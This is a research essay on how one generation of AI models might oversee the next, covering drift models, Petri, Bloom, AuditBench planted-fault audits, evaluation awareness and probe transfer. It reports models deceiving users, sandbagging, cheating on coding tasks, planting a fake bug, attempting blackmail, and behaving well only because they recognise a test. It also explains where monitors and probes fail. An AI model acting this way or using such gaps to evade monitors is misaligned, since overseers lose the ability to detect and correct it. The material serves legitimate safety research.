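If T is zero, alignment decays exponentially, halving roughly every 1.4 units of time when hD is 0.5. As long as some oversight continues, the result is milder than the paper's language about runaway risk might suggest. D is a difference between two shares, so it cannot exceed 1, and alignment never settles below T/(T + h). How reassuring that floor is depends on T and h, which nobody has measured. The floor is 0.5 if both are 1, but only 0.09 if T is 0.1 and h is still 1.

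This equation also represents alignment as a single number, so a value of 0.80 could mean either small faults everywhere or one disastrous fault in a dimension that no one has tested.

### Can AI do the verifying?

T counts only human time, but Catalini, Hui and Wu also consider AI checkers, which they expect to create false confidence. AI checking is cheap, so many more tasks will appear verifiable, but a checker that resembles the system it checks will tend to miss the same mistakes. They represent this by multiplying h by a penalty well above 1, which they assume rather than estimate.

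AI checking helps whenever the penalty is smaller than the factor by which it shrinks the gap, D. If AI checkers reduce D from 0.5 to 0.1 and the penalty is 3, with T and h at 1 as before, the drift term falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and alignment settles at 0.77 instead of 0.67. A penalty of 5 cancels the benefit, and a penalty of 10 lowers alignment to 0.50. The paper's discussion suggests that the gap only appears to shrink. If so, D stays at 0.5 and any penalty above 1 does harm, but then the pessimistic conclusion is already contained in the assumption that AI checking doesn't reduce D.

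A single penalty also seems too coarse. An AI judge from the same model family may well share the successor's blind spots, but a script that counts deleted files is not related to the successor in this way, even if an AI wrote it. The paper favours investment in *observability*, meaning tools that let human experts see problems with less effort, and it accepts that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. Plans for using one generation to oversee the next involve plenty of both AI-built probes that humans validate on known cases, which would presumably count as observability, and AIs judging alone, which would count as a hazard.

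EleutherAI makes nearly the opposite assumption. Its central case assumes that AI labour that equals people at building AI also equals them at building monitoring, and it has no term for shared errors. If shared errors made half of that monitoring useless, its central path would lose its plateau too. Much of the disagreement between the two theories comes from their assumptions about how independent an AI overseer's mistakes are, which neither theory measures.

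### Small steps and growing labour

The case for optimism begins with how small each step is. Generation N has to oversee only N+1, which is somewhat more capable and probably quite similar, so most of N's tests should still apply. Nobody has to oversee a superintelligence with today's tools, and people have to check only the early generations directly. Carlsmith compares evaluating the research of a model at the level of top human experts to evaluating a peer's, which is difficult but familiar.

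Oversight labour should also grow. A developer with a more capable model has a more capable auditor, and can run thousands of copies of it. If the developer devotes a constant share of its AI labour to oversight, oversight labour grows as fast as the total. Overseers of AI also have unusual experimental access, since they can rerun a model in the same situation, alter its internals and see what changes. Carlsmith adds that if human researchers could eventually have solved the problem unaided, an equivalent amount of AI labour could in principle solve it too, and probably sooner.

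A slightly more capable model can still behave very differently. A model that can work for a day instead of an hour may score only slightly better on most tests, but people will give it tasks and access that its predecessor never had. Claude Mythos Preview's recklessness emerged in that kind of work.

Overseers also need time between steps to find faults. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) combines the growth of computing power with the fall in the amount needed for a given level of performance, and finds that effective computing power doubles about every 3.7 months, even before AI takes over the research. If a fault takes six months of real use to appear, effective computing power will have tripled by then, and the successor may already be in training.

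Gradual change may even be harder to notice. EleutherAI compared two simulated routes to near-total loss of control. When leakage jumped suddenly, as in the published scenario *AI 2027*, observed misbehaviour rose noticeably and then fell, because uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways of hiding. The gradual route produced no obvious signal. That route is only an illustration, since it starts with coverage of about 7%, and EleutherAI considers anything below 30% implausible today.

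Growth in labour helps only to the extent that AI does the reading. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through about 100 million words. People could read roughly one part in 10,000, and a smaller share each year as computing power grew. They would depend on AI-written summaries for the rest, and those summaries might leave out the very faults that nobody has thought to look for.

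Extra labour may also bring diminishing returns. EleutherAI assumes that tripling the investment in monitoring triples the monitoring. But its comparison with *AI 2027* treats square-root returns as plausible, which means ten times the spending produces about three times the output. With those returns, tripling the monitoring would cost about nine times as much.

### Scores and spending

A developer may not divide its AI labour evenly between oversight and capability. Lermen argues that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to score and verify. An automated researcher can test whether code runs and optimise against the result. His example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best reported scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to above 85% by early 2026. Corrigibility and the absence of deception, by contrast, are hard even to define.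 A model that recognises an alignment test can also behave well until the test ends, but it cannot fake solving a problem that is beyond it.

Capability scores can mislead too. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that this benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, after finding that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Some alignment work also has usable scores. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied made good progress on ten alignment failures because benchmarks for those failures existed.

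An unmeasured dimension has no score until someone creates a way to measure it. Lermen's argument is therefore strongest for finding new dimensions and weaker for correcting known faults. If he is right, automation could make repairs much faster while barely speeding up the discovery of new dimensions, and a developer's progress reports would still look excellent.

Firms may also decide not to spend their AI labour on oversight. Carlsmith notes that even with a model good enough at alignment research, the plan could fail because the developer runs out of time or gives the work too little computing power, staff or money. Catalini, Hui and Wu explain that a firm might knowingly underspend because it pays the full cost of its own checking, while the resulting safety knowledge and tools benefit everyone. A firm that bears only a tenth of the harm from a failure will stop checking when another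 pound spent would still prevent ten pounds of harm. They propose stricter liability and compulsory insurance so that firms bear more of the cost of failures.

EleutherAI's forecasts assume that developers never change how much they spend on safety, whatever they observe. This may be too pessimistic, because a developer that sees misbehaviour rising can move labour into oversight or pause training, which is the restraint Carlsmith describes. But developers can't respond to misbehaviour they don't detect.

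### Whether errors correct themselves

If each generation has a 95% chance of catching every serious fault in the next, the chance that twenty generations all succeed is about 36%. This assumes that no later generation catches what an earlier one missed. That assumption would be wrong inside Christiano's basin of attraction, the region where alignment errors correct themselves. The drift factor there is below 1 in every direction, so a fault that one generation misses is smaller in the next.

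The basin of attraction may be thin along some dimensions, so that small errors there don't get corrected. A system that is slightly too eager to please might readily help people correct its eagerness, but one with a slightly wrong idea of who its overseers are might help the wrong people and carefully build a successor that does the same.

More dimensions also seem to offer more ways to leave the basin. Suppose errors have a 99% chance of shrinking along each dimension, independently of the others. With 100 dimensions, the chance that errors shrink along all of them is 37%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in 10,000. On this view, each new thing that models can do makes the basin less likely.

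A defender of the basin can reply that the dimensions are not independent, because one argument may cover them all. A system that wants its overseers to find and correct its mistakes has a reason to help with any mistake, including kinds that nobody has named. If this motive is what keeps errors in check, the number of dimensions does not matter.

This reply seems right about motive, provided that the wish for correction is itself sound. It is weaker on detection, because a system that wants its errors corrected can still miss those it cannot recognise. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* raises this problem, arguing that testing and fixing will run out of detectable problems before reaching the main ones. A corrigible generation N would probably search harder than an indifferent one and would volunteer oddities in its own behaviour, which would both raise the discovery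 rate. But along a dimension where the search still finds nothing, good intentions alone do not reduce the error, and training may increase it.

Even where errors return to a fixed level, that level may be a bad one. EleutherAI's central path reaches the same state from different starting points and returns to it after small disturbances, but in that state a quarter of AI labour is uncooperative.

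## Experiments in which AI systems find untested behaviours and write tests for them

The theories above assume a rate at which AI systems find new faults. Since 2025, researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, have built tools that do parts of this search and have tested how well the tools work. Who decided what to look for matters a great deal in judging the results, because finding new instances of a known fault does not widen coverage.

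### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that automates most of the work of auditing a model. A person starts an audit by writing a *seed instruction*, usually a few sentences describing a scenario to try. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor must play a user who doesn't realise they are near the start of a manic episode, and see whether the model will support irrational or destructive plans.

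An auditor model then writes the user's messages and the standing instructions for the target model (the one under test), invents tools for the target to use, and makes up the results those tools return. The auditor adapts to the target's responses. If the target refuses to go along with a plan, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach, or write the first words of the target's reply itself. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the worst. Anthropic used Petri to recreate, in about 15 minutes, an evaluation that had taken more than an afternoon to build by hand.

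The 2025 pilot ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the scores were meaningful only as comparisons, because an average depends on how many seeds invite a given fault. One finding that remains relevant is that GPT-5, as a judge, rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. Shared error would produce this pattern, but a difference in standards could too.

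People chose both the seeds and the dimensions. Anthropic reported that models at the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions, but good at varying a seed that someone else had written.

Petri leaves some room for unexpected behaviour through two catch-all dimensions, "misaligned behavior" and "needs attention". Anthropic noticed that judges occasionally gave a transcript a high score for misalignment even when the scoring rules explicitly excluded what had happened, so it added spare dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" to absorb these cases. That makes sense for getting clean scores, but a transcript with a high catch-all score and low scores on every specific dimension may be the most interesting output for someone looking for unlisted faults.

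In the pilot's case study, Petri produced episodes in which models working inside fictional companies reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, and researchers worked out what the episodes had in common. Anthropic had already described such reporting in an earlier system card, but the researchers were surprised that models sometimes reported companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. After reading transcripts, they proposed four factors that might explain the reports, including how much autonomy the model had and whether the company's leaders were involved, and tested each by removing it.

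Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. The new seeds cover situations such as several AI agents colluding, or a target being able to call on another model with no safety limits. They do not amount to 70 new dimensions, since many seeds can test the same fault. The release also included changes meant to make the audits harder to recognise as tests, with results described below. According to Anthropic's advice on writing seeds, its researchers spend most of their time on a step that Petri does not automate, which is brainstorming behaviours that a model might show, drawing on real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues.

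Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that development passed to an independent non-profit the same month. According to Anthropic, the main changes let users adjust the auditor and target separately, run audits inside the software that surrounds a model in real use, and use Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. None of these changes has an AI system decide what to test.

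### Bloom

Bloom starts once somebody has described a fault and wants to know how often it occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide its work into four stages:

1. *Understanding.* An agent reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. *Ideation.* It devises detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user and a setting.
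3. *Rollout.* An agent plays out the scenarios with the target in parallel, simulating the user and the results of any tools.
4. *Judgement.* A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues produced tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. One of the behaviours was delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's delusions. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

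To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical ordering), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was closest at the top and bottom of the scale, which matters most for a pass mark. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so the comparison probably favours those models.

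The researchers also gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly and checked whether Bloom could distinguish them from ordinary models. It could in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the test had worked.

The choice of AI system for each stage can change the result considerably. One of the odd behaviours was a tendency to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. The altered and ordinary models differed by about six points when other models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. A developer who used GPT-5 would have had a correctly named and described test that barely measured the behaviour.

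### Searching for categories of question

Fixed sets of test questions are too small to catch rare failures. Automated attacks can find failures, but often with strange strings of text that no real user would type. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for something in between, namely categories of ordinary question that tend to produce bad answers. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)

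One model proposes a category in plain language, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. Another model writes realistic questions that fit the category, and the target model answers them. A scoring model estimates how badly each answer violates a chosen principle, such as "the assistant should not be sexist", and the category's score combines these estimates. A filter discards questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

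Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of improving the categories. In the first, they trained the model that proposes them, rewarding it for categories that scored highly. The second method keeps a pool of the questions that have produced the worst answers so far, asks a strong language model what they have in common, writes new questions to fit that description, and repeats. Finding what the questions have in common resembles the step in the oversight loop where generation N has to say what several odd episodes share.

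Both methods beat random sampling in every comparison. The comparisons covered all 12 of the researchers' principles on one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three of the principles on three other models. The searches also found failures that the researchers had not anticipated, on seven models in all. A request for funny names for women's courses produced sexist jokes. Questions about future technology were far more likely to produce predictions of AI rule when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list, a combination that a human tester seems unlikely to think of.

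The faults were violations of principles that people had written, but the AI discovered the circumstances in which they occur. This is valuable because a sexism test with no questions about course names would have missed the sexist jokes. However, the method can't detect a fault that none of the 12 principles covers.

### A benchmark of 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) shows what tools like these can produce when people use them together. Petrova and Burden chose 37 behaviours from AI incident records, red-teaming experience, the safety literature and developers' system cards. They wrote some scenarios by hand and generated others with Petri and parts of Bloom, and people reviewed every generated scenario. They ran the resulting 904 scenarios on 24 models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Average scores out of 5 ran from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66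 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Scores on several behaviours were close to the maximum for nearly every model:

| Behaviour | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 |
| Sandbagging (hiding abilities) | 4.83 |
| Harmful content | 4.65 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 |
| Self-preferential bias | 4.58 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 |
| Strategic deception | 2.96 |
| Privacy protection | 2.56 |

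The bottom three rows are there for comparison. Petrova and Burden leave open whether models handle the high-scoring behaviours well or the scenarios are too easy. Either way, a test near its ceiling cannot show much improvement in the next generation. The score for evaluation awareness needs particular caution, because a model that silently recognised a test and therefore behaved well would presumably score as highly as one that noticed nothing.

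Petrova and Burden's check on their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, found a problem that Bloom's check could not have detected. Five people rated each of 50 conversations, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84. The raters and the judge also marked which specific failures they had seen, but their agreement on these was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that unclear definitions or the design of the rating form may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that an AI judge can rate how badly a conversation went without reliably identifying what went wrong. That is enough for ranking models, but not for naming a new dimension.

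The benchmark also provides evidence on whether dimensions are linked, a question the numerical model left to experiment. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a single underlying factor accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might therefore predict how it will behave on dimensions nobody has tested. If so, unmeasured error would be less of a threat than the simple equation implies.

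I would not put much weight on this yet, one might say, for a statistical reason and a practical one.

The sample has fewer models than behaviours, so the factor may not appear in a larger one. The pattern may also show only that some developers train carefully against every known fault and others do not, in which case it would be weak evidence about faults that no developer knows of. Even in this sample, self-preservation tended slightly in the opposite direction.

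### Who chose the fault

| Method | What people supply | What the AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Seed instructions and scoring dimensions | Scenarios, conversations and scores |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour | Scenarios, conversations and scores |
| Abstractive red-teaming | Principles the model should follow | Categories of question that lead to violations |
| Planted-fault audits | A hidden fault, and the information that one exists | A written guess at what the fault is |

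There is strong evidence that AI can find new instances of known faults. In December 2022, Anthropic reported that more than 150 evaluations written by language models had uncovered novel behaviours. There is much less evidence that AI can identify a new kind of fault without a person telling it what to look for. Experiments with planted faults come closest to testing this, because the auditing agent has to describe a fault that nobody has described to it.

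### Looking for planted faults

In the largest such experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, appear only in particular contexts.

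The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on example conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method and a stricter one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that without this training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The stricter method cut both figures to 2% or less.

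An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was told that there was something to find, but not what. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was correct.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
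| Chat plus internal adjustments meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat plus many automatically generated openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat plus many automatically generated prompts for the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many automatically generated pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools avoid the effects of the target's training by asking it to do something other than answer as an assistant. They made no difference when the agent used them by hand, with success rates of 34.5% to 35%. They helped only when a second model generated a wide variety of inputs and ran them all. Agents working by hand tended to try a promising tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from searching more widely, which is some evidence that plentiful AI labour can raise the discovery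 rate.

However, the improvement depended heavily on how the models were trained. On models trained with documents, continuing raw text raised the success rate to 86.6% after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stricter kind. On models trained with example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stricter training.

The agent easily found flattery, self-promotion and inappropriate emotional bonding by chatting with the target models. It often missed behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, because those contexts never came up. One model praised the work of Anthropic researchers extravagantly but treated everyone else normally. The agent discovered this by having the model write messages as a user. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it wrote messages in which users introduced themselves as Anthropic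 researchers. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with extravagant praise.

Repeating an audit does not solve this problem, because the successes clustered. Five investigations would therefore find the fault less often than the 89% expected if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success. With chat alone, the agent identified a planted attitude to animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but on one group of models it never identified the opposition to AI regulation. On that group, a tool that describes a model's internal activations in plain language raised the rate from zero to 88%.

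Petri, which did poorly overall, is a similar case. Its summaries helped the agent find excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 with chat alone, but reduced its successes on animal welfare from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to Petri's default seeds, which mostly set up opportunities for sabotage. The people who wrote the seeds had in effect chosen which faults the AI would be good at finding.

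Some tools reliably produced output that pointed to the hidden behaviour, yet the agent still failed to identify it. It followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and took it for an incidental quirk. A better probe or more transcripts would not necessarily fix these failures, because the search had already found the fault and the agent did not recognise it.

### Planted faults and natural ones

These success rates are not directly comparable with the discovery rate in the numerical model, where a drift factor of 1.5 required a rate above one third, because the agent's task was easier than a real search. The agent knew there was a fault, and it had ten guesses that researchers could check against a known answer. A real developer with ten guesses has to investigate all ten and may find that none is right. The planted faults were also ones that people had already thought of and could describe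 in a sentence, so the results cannot show how well an agent would recognise a fault for which nobody yet has a concept.

Planting a fault can also leave traces. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour sometimes more or less recite them, which probably explains why having the model continue raw text worked so well. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after the fault is planted, and isolates the behaviour by keeping only the dominant direction of the difference. A fault that emerged over months of general training might not be concentrated in one direction.

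In other respects natural faults should be easier to find. Most models have had no training to hide them, and many faults show up in ordinary use, as the self-promotion in Bloom's comparison model did. A developer can also read logs of real work and use a stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was limited to 25,000 tokens per investigation. Results also depend on how obvious a planted fault is. In January 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether its audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and concluded that they could, but overt sabotage is close to the easiest case.

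This does not settle which kind of fault is harder to find on average. A more troubling problem for using one generation to oversee the next is that AuditBench involves conversations, whereas Claude Mythos Preview's recklessness appeared in long stretches of real work. Planting faults of that kind in an experiment would be more informative, though much more expensive.

### Evaluation awareness

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Researchers have several ways of checking whether a model has recognised a test, but each has a weakness.

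The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in one. This misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic tried to include such cases in its figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview. Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it looks real, but models make confident mistakes. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes classed genuine coding sessions as tests.

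They prefer a measure called the *realism win rate*. A judge model sees a test transcript beside a real one and has to pick out the test, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it chooses wrongly. The rate would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable. It was 4.6% for Petri audits that gave the target a coding task with a test that was impossible to pass.

Some clues that a scenario is a test are obvious, and researchers can remove them. The simulated users in Petri's first version used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do, and one scenario contained messages dated 2024, which a more recently trained model could recognise as out of date. Other clues come from the scenario itself, and researchers cannot remove them without removing the test. For example, a model might learn that it will be shut down and also happen to have the means to prevent it.

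Anthropic tried two ways to reduce spoken evaluation awareness in Petri 2.0. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if it seemed implausible, and staff rewrote the seeds to give the auditor more concrete detail. On Claude models, the median relative reduction was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new seeds and 47.3% with both, so about half of the awareness remained even with both changes. Several models also took fewer unprompted actions. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic judged that the opportunities to misbehave had probably become so subtle that the models overlooked them. A lower score after such a change may therefore reflect a test that has stopped working rather than better behaviour.

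Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, which raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about shutdown, however, the rate was still near zero with the real materials alone. Rewriting the seed alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations in which users made harmful requests also looked like tests to the judge, which suggests that part of the problem is what models expect real use to look like.

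More realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks. Perhaps suspecting a test had little effect on its behaviour in this setting, in which case the older results were sound. Kissane and colleagues point out another possibility: models might change their behaviour only when almost certain whether they are being tested, and a win rate of 32.8% may be too low to reveal that.

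Petri's add-on Dish runs the target inside real coding software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the software then controls the target's instructions and tools, which the auditor controlled before. This removes many artificial details, but it also gives the auditor less freedom to construct unusual situations, which are often the ones worth testing.

Realistic audits may become harder to build with each generation. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 built more realistic audits than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and that judge models differed greatly in their ability to spot a test. When generation N audits its successor, a weaker model builds a test that a stronger one may recognise. If generation N also judges the test's realism, it may miss signs that N+1 would notice, so its score could be too high.

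## Experiments with probes and monitors used on successor models

Probes and monitors can run during real work, which partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. But they depend more on the particular model than audits do. A developer can put the same test question to every generation, but a probe is fitted to one model's internal activations, and a monitor's settings are suited to one model's behaviour. The developer therefore has to check how many of the old probes and monitors still work on each new generation.

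### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for recklessness, a developer collects a few hundred examples. In half of them a model takes a step that its instructions forbid, and in the other half it follows its instructions. The developer runs the examples through the model and records the activations at one layer. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers for each word fragment, which the developer might average over the last few fragments. A standard fitting procedure then chooses a weight for each number so that the weighted total tends to be high for the reckless examples and low for the others.

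The weights form a vector, w. To score a new activation, x, the probe computes the dot product w · x by multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding the results. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the activation. With two numbers instead of 4,096, the weights might be (2, −1) and the threshold 3. An activation of (3, 1) would then score 6 − 1 = 5 and be flagged, while (1, 1) would score 1 and pass.

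A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Researchers often compare probes by AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their best probes roughly matched language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

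### What an AI system can and cannot supply

Generation N could do most of the work of building a probe for its successor. It can write the contrasting examples, label them and try out designs. Kramár and colleagues automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best achievable result.

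AlphaEvolve improves whatever score its users give it, and that score can be misleading. Some of the early improvement seems to have been luck, because a probe's score varies with its random starting point. In a related search for test attacks, some attempts scored well by crashing the server, because the scoring rule counted a missing response as a success. The researchers had to notice this and change the rule.

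The AI cannot by itself supply ground truth, meaning a reliable judgement of whether each example shows the fault. Security specialists labelled many of the examples for the cyberattack probes. A specialist can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful, but it is much harder to establish whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. If generation N labels the examples and misses a subtle kind of recklessness, the probe will learn to miss it too and will still score very well against those labels.

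Even with correct labels, a probe can learn the wrong pattern. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Both questions contain the same alarming word, so a keyword detector would do badly. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On a second set of prompts, that advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. They had partly learned to detect whether a prompt sounded harmful. Similarly, a recklessness probe could learn to detect any mention of deleting files.

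### When the inputs change

A probe can fail on longer prompts even if the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest design, which averages scores over the whole prompt, missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much. Newer designs that use the highest-scoring short stretch of a prompt largely solved the problem without that training. The design the researchers selected missed about 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones, although attacks adapted to avoid detection remained a problem for every method.

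A probe validated on one generation's hour-long sessions may therefore be of little use in the next generation's day-long sessions, even if both models have the same fault.

The findings informed Google's use of probes in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers also recommend a cascade, in which a language model checks only the prompts for which the probe's result is uncertain. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. These results concern requests from users, and are much weaker evidence about detecting a model's own misbehaviour, for which labelled examples are scarcer.

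### Moving a probe to a new model

Suppose the successor computes the same two quantities as in the small example but stores them in the opposite order. The reckless activation is now (1, 3) instead of (3, 1). The old weights give it a score of 2 − 3 = −1, so the probe does not flag it. Real models differ in more complicated ways. They may have different numbers of activations, which leaves the dot product undefined, and training can give the same direction a different meaning in each model.

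The obvious remedy is to fit a new probe. This is easy when the old examples still apply, because the developer can run them through the successor. It is harder when the examples must come from the successor's own misbehaviour, which may be rare or take a new form.

Another remedy is to translate. The developer runs the same ordinary texts through both models and fits a matrix M and an offset b that predict the old model's activations, h_old, from the new model's, h_new:

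h_old ≈ M h_new + b

Applying the old probe to both sides gives

w · h_old ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_new + w · b

The weights for the new model are therefore Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and the constant w · b is added to every score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives this rule and notes that the new probe works only if M happens to match up the directions along which the two models represent the concept, because the fitting uses no examples of that concept.

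*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe translated from a 70-million-parameter language model to a 160-million-parameter one did about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, did not transfer without further training.

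*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example texts, which removes the need for the matrix. Every model then produces a list of angles of the same length, and a probe trained on one model can run on another without labels from the second.

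The transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing on average, but results varied widely. For predicting the right answer to general-knowledge questions, AUC barely changed, from 0.962 to 0.959. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, losing over 40% of the advantage. For detecting unsafe responses in one dataset, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even after the researchers had picked the most promising source model. They also found that transfer can fail when a probe trained directly on the new model would work, so a failed transfer does not show that the fault is gone from the new model.

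Probes transfer more easily when the successor is built from the same base model. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two later versions of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC on the original test set changed by no more than 0.027. In one set of successors, rotation alone would have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. They kept 88% to 98%, apparently because some of the rotation was towards directions in which the prompts hardly differ.

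AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score on the successor rose by the same amount, AUC would stay the same but the old threshold would produce more flags. So a developer would still need known cases from the successor to reset the threshold. A new generation also often has a new base model. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with deliberately hidden harmful behaviour, in which a detector worked across models with the same base but not across different bases.

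Transferring probes and monitors to a successor model reduces the labour needed to keep measuring old dimensions and leaves more for finding new ones, but it does not itself measure any new dimension.

### Reading concepts that nobody chose

Finding a new dimension requires a tool that can reveal something the developer did not think to look for. Sparse autoencoders can do this in principle, and AI systems can automatically name each feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common. Other tools describe an activation in free text, which can express more but may also include details that are not there.

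Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a simpler method, which they call the Jacobian lens, on Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the model's final-layer activations, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. Multiplying a new activation by J, then applying the model's own steps for turning final activations into words, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point.

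The lists often contain words that the model never writes. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and turned to planting a fake one. "Panic" ranked highly when the model made this switch, and "fake" ranked highly when it wrote the word "add", before its text suggested any deception. In a model that earlier researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests. These words almost never ranked highly in a comparison model.

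The method can also check for evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive, but in 71% of runs it remarked that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions associated with words such as "fictional" and "simulation", the remarks fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The absence of blackmail in the original runs therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, although in most runs after the removal it still refused for ethical reasons.

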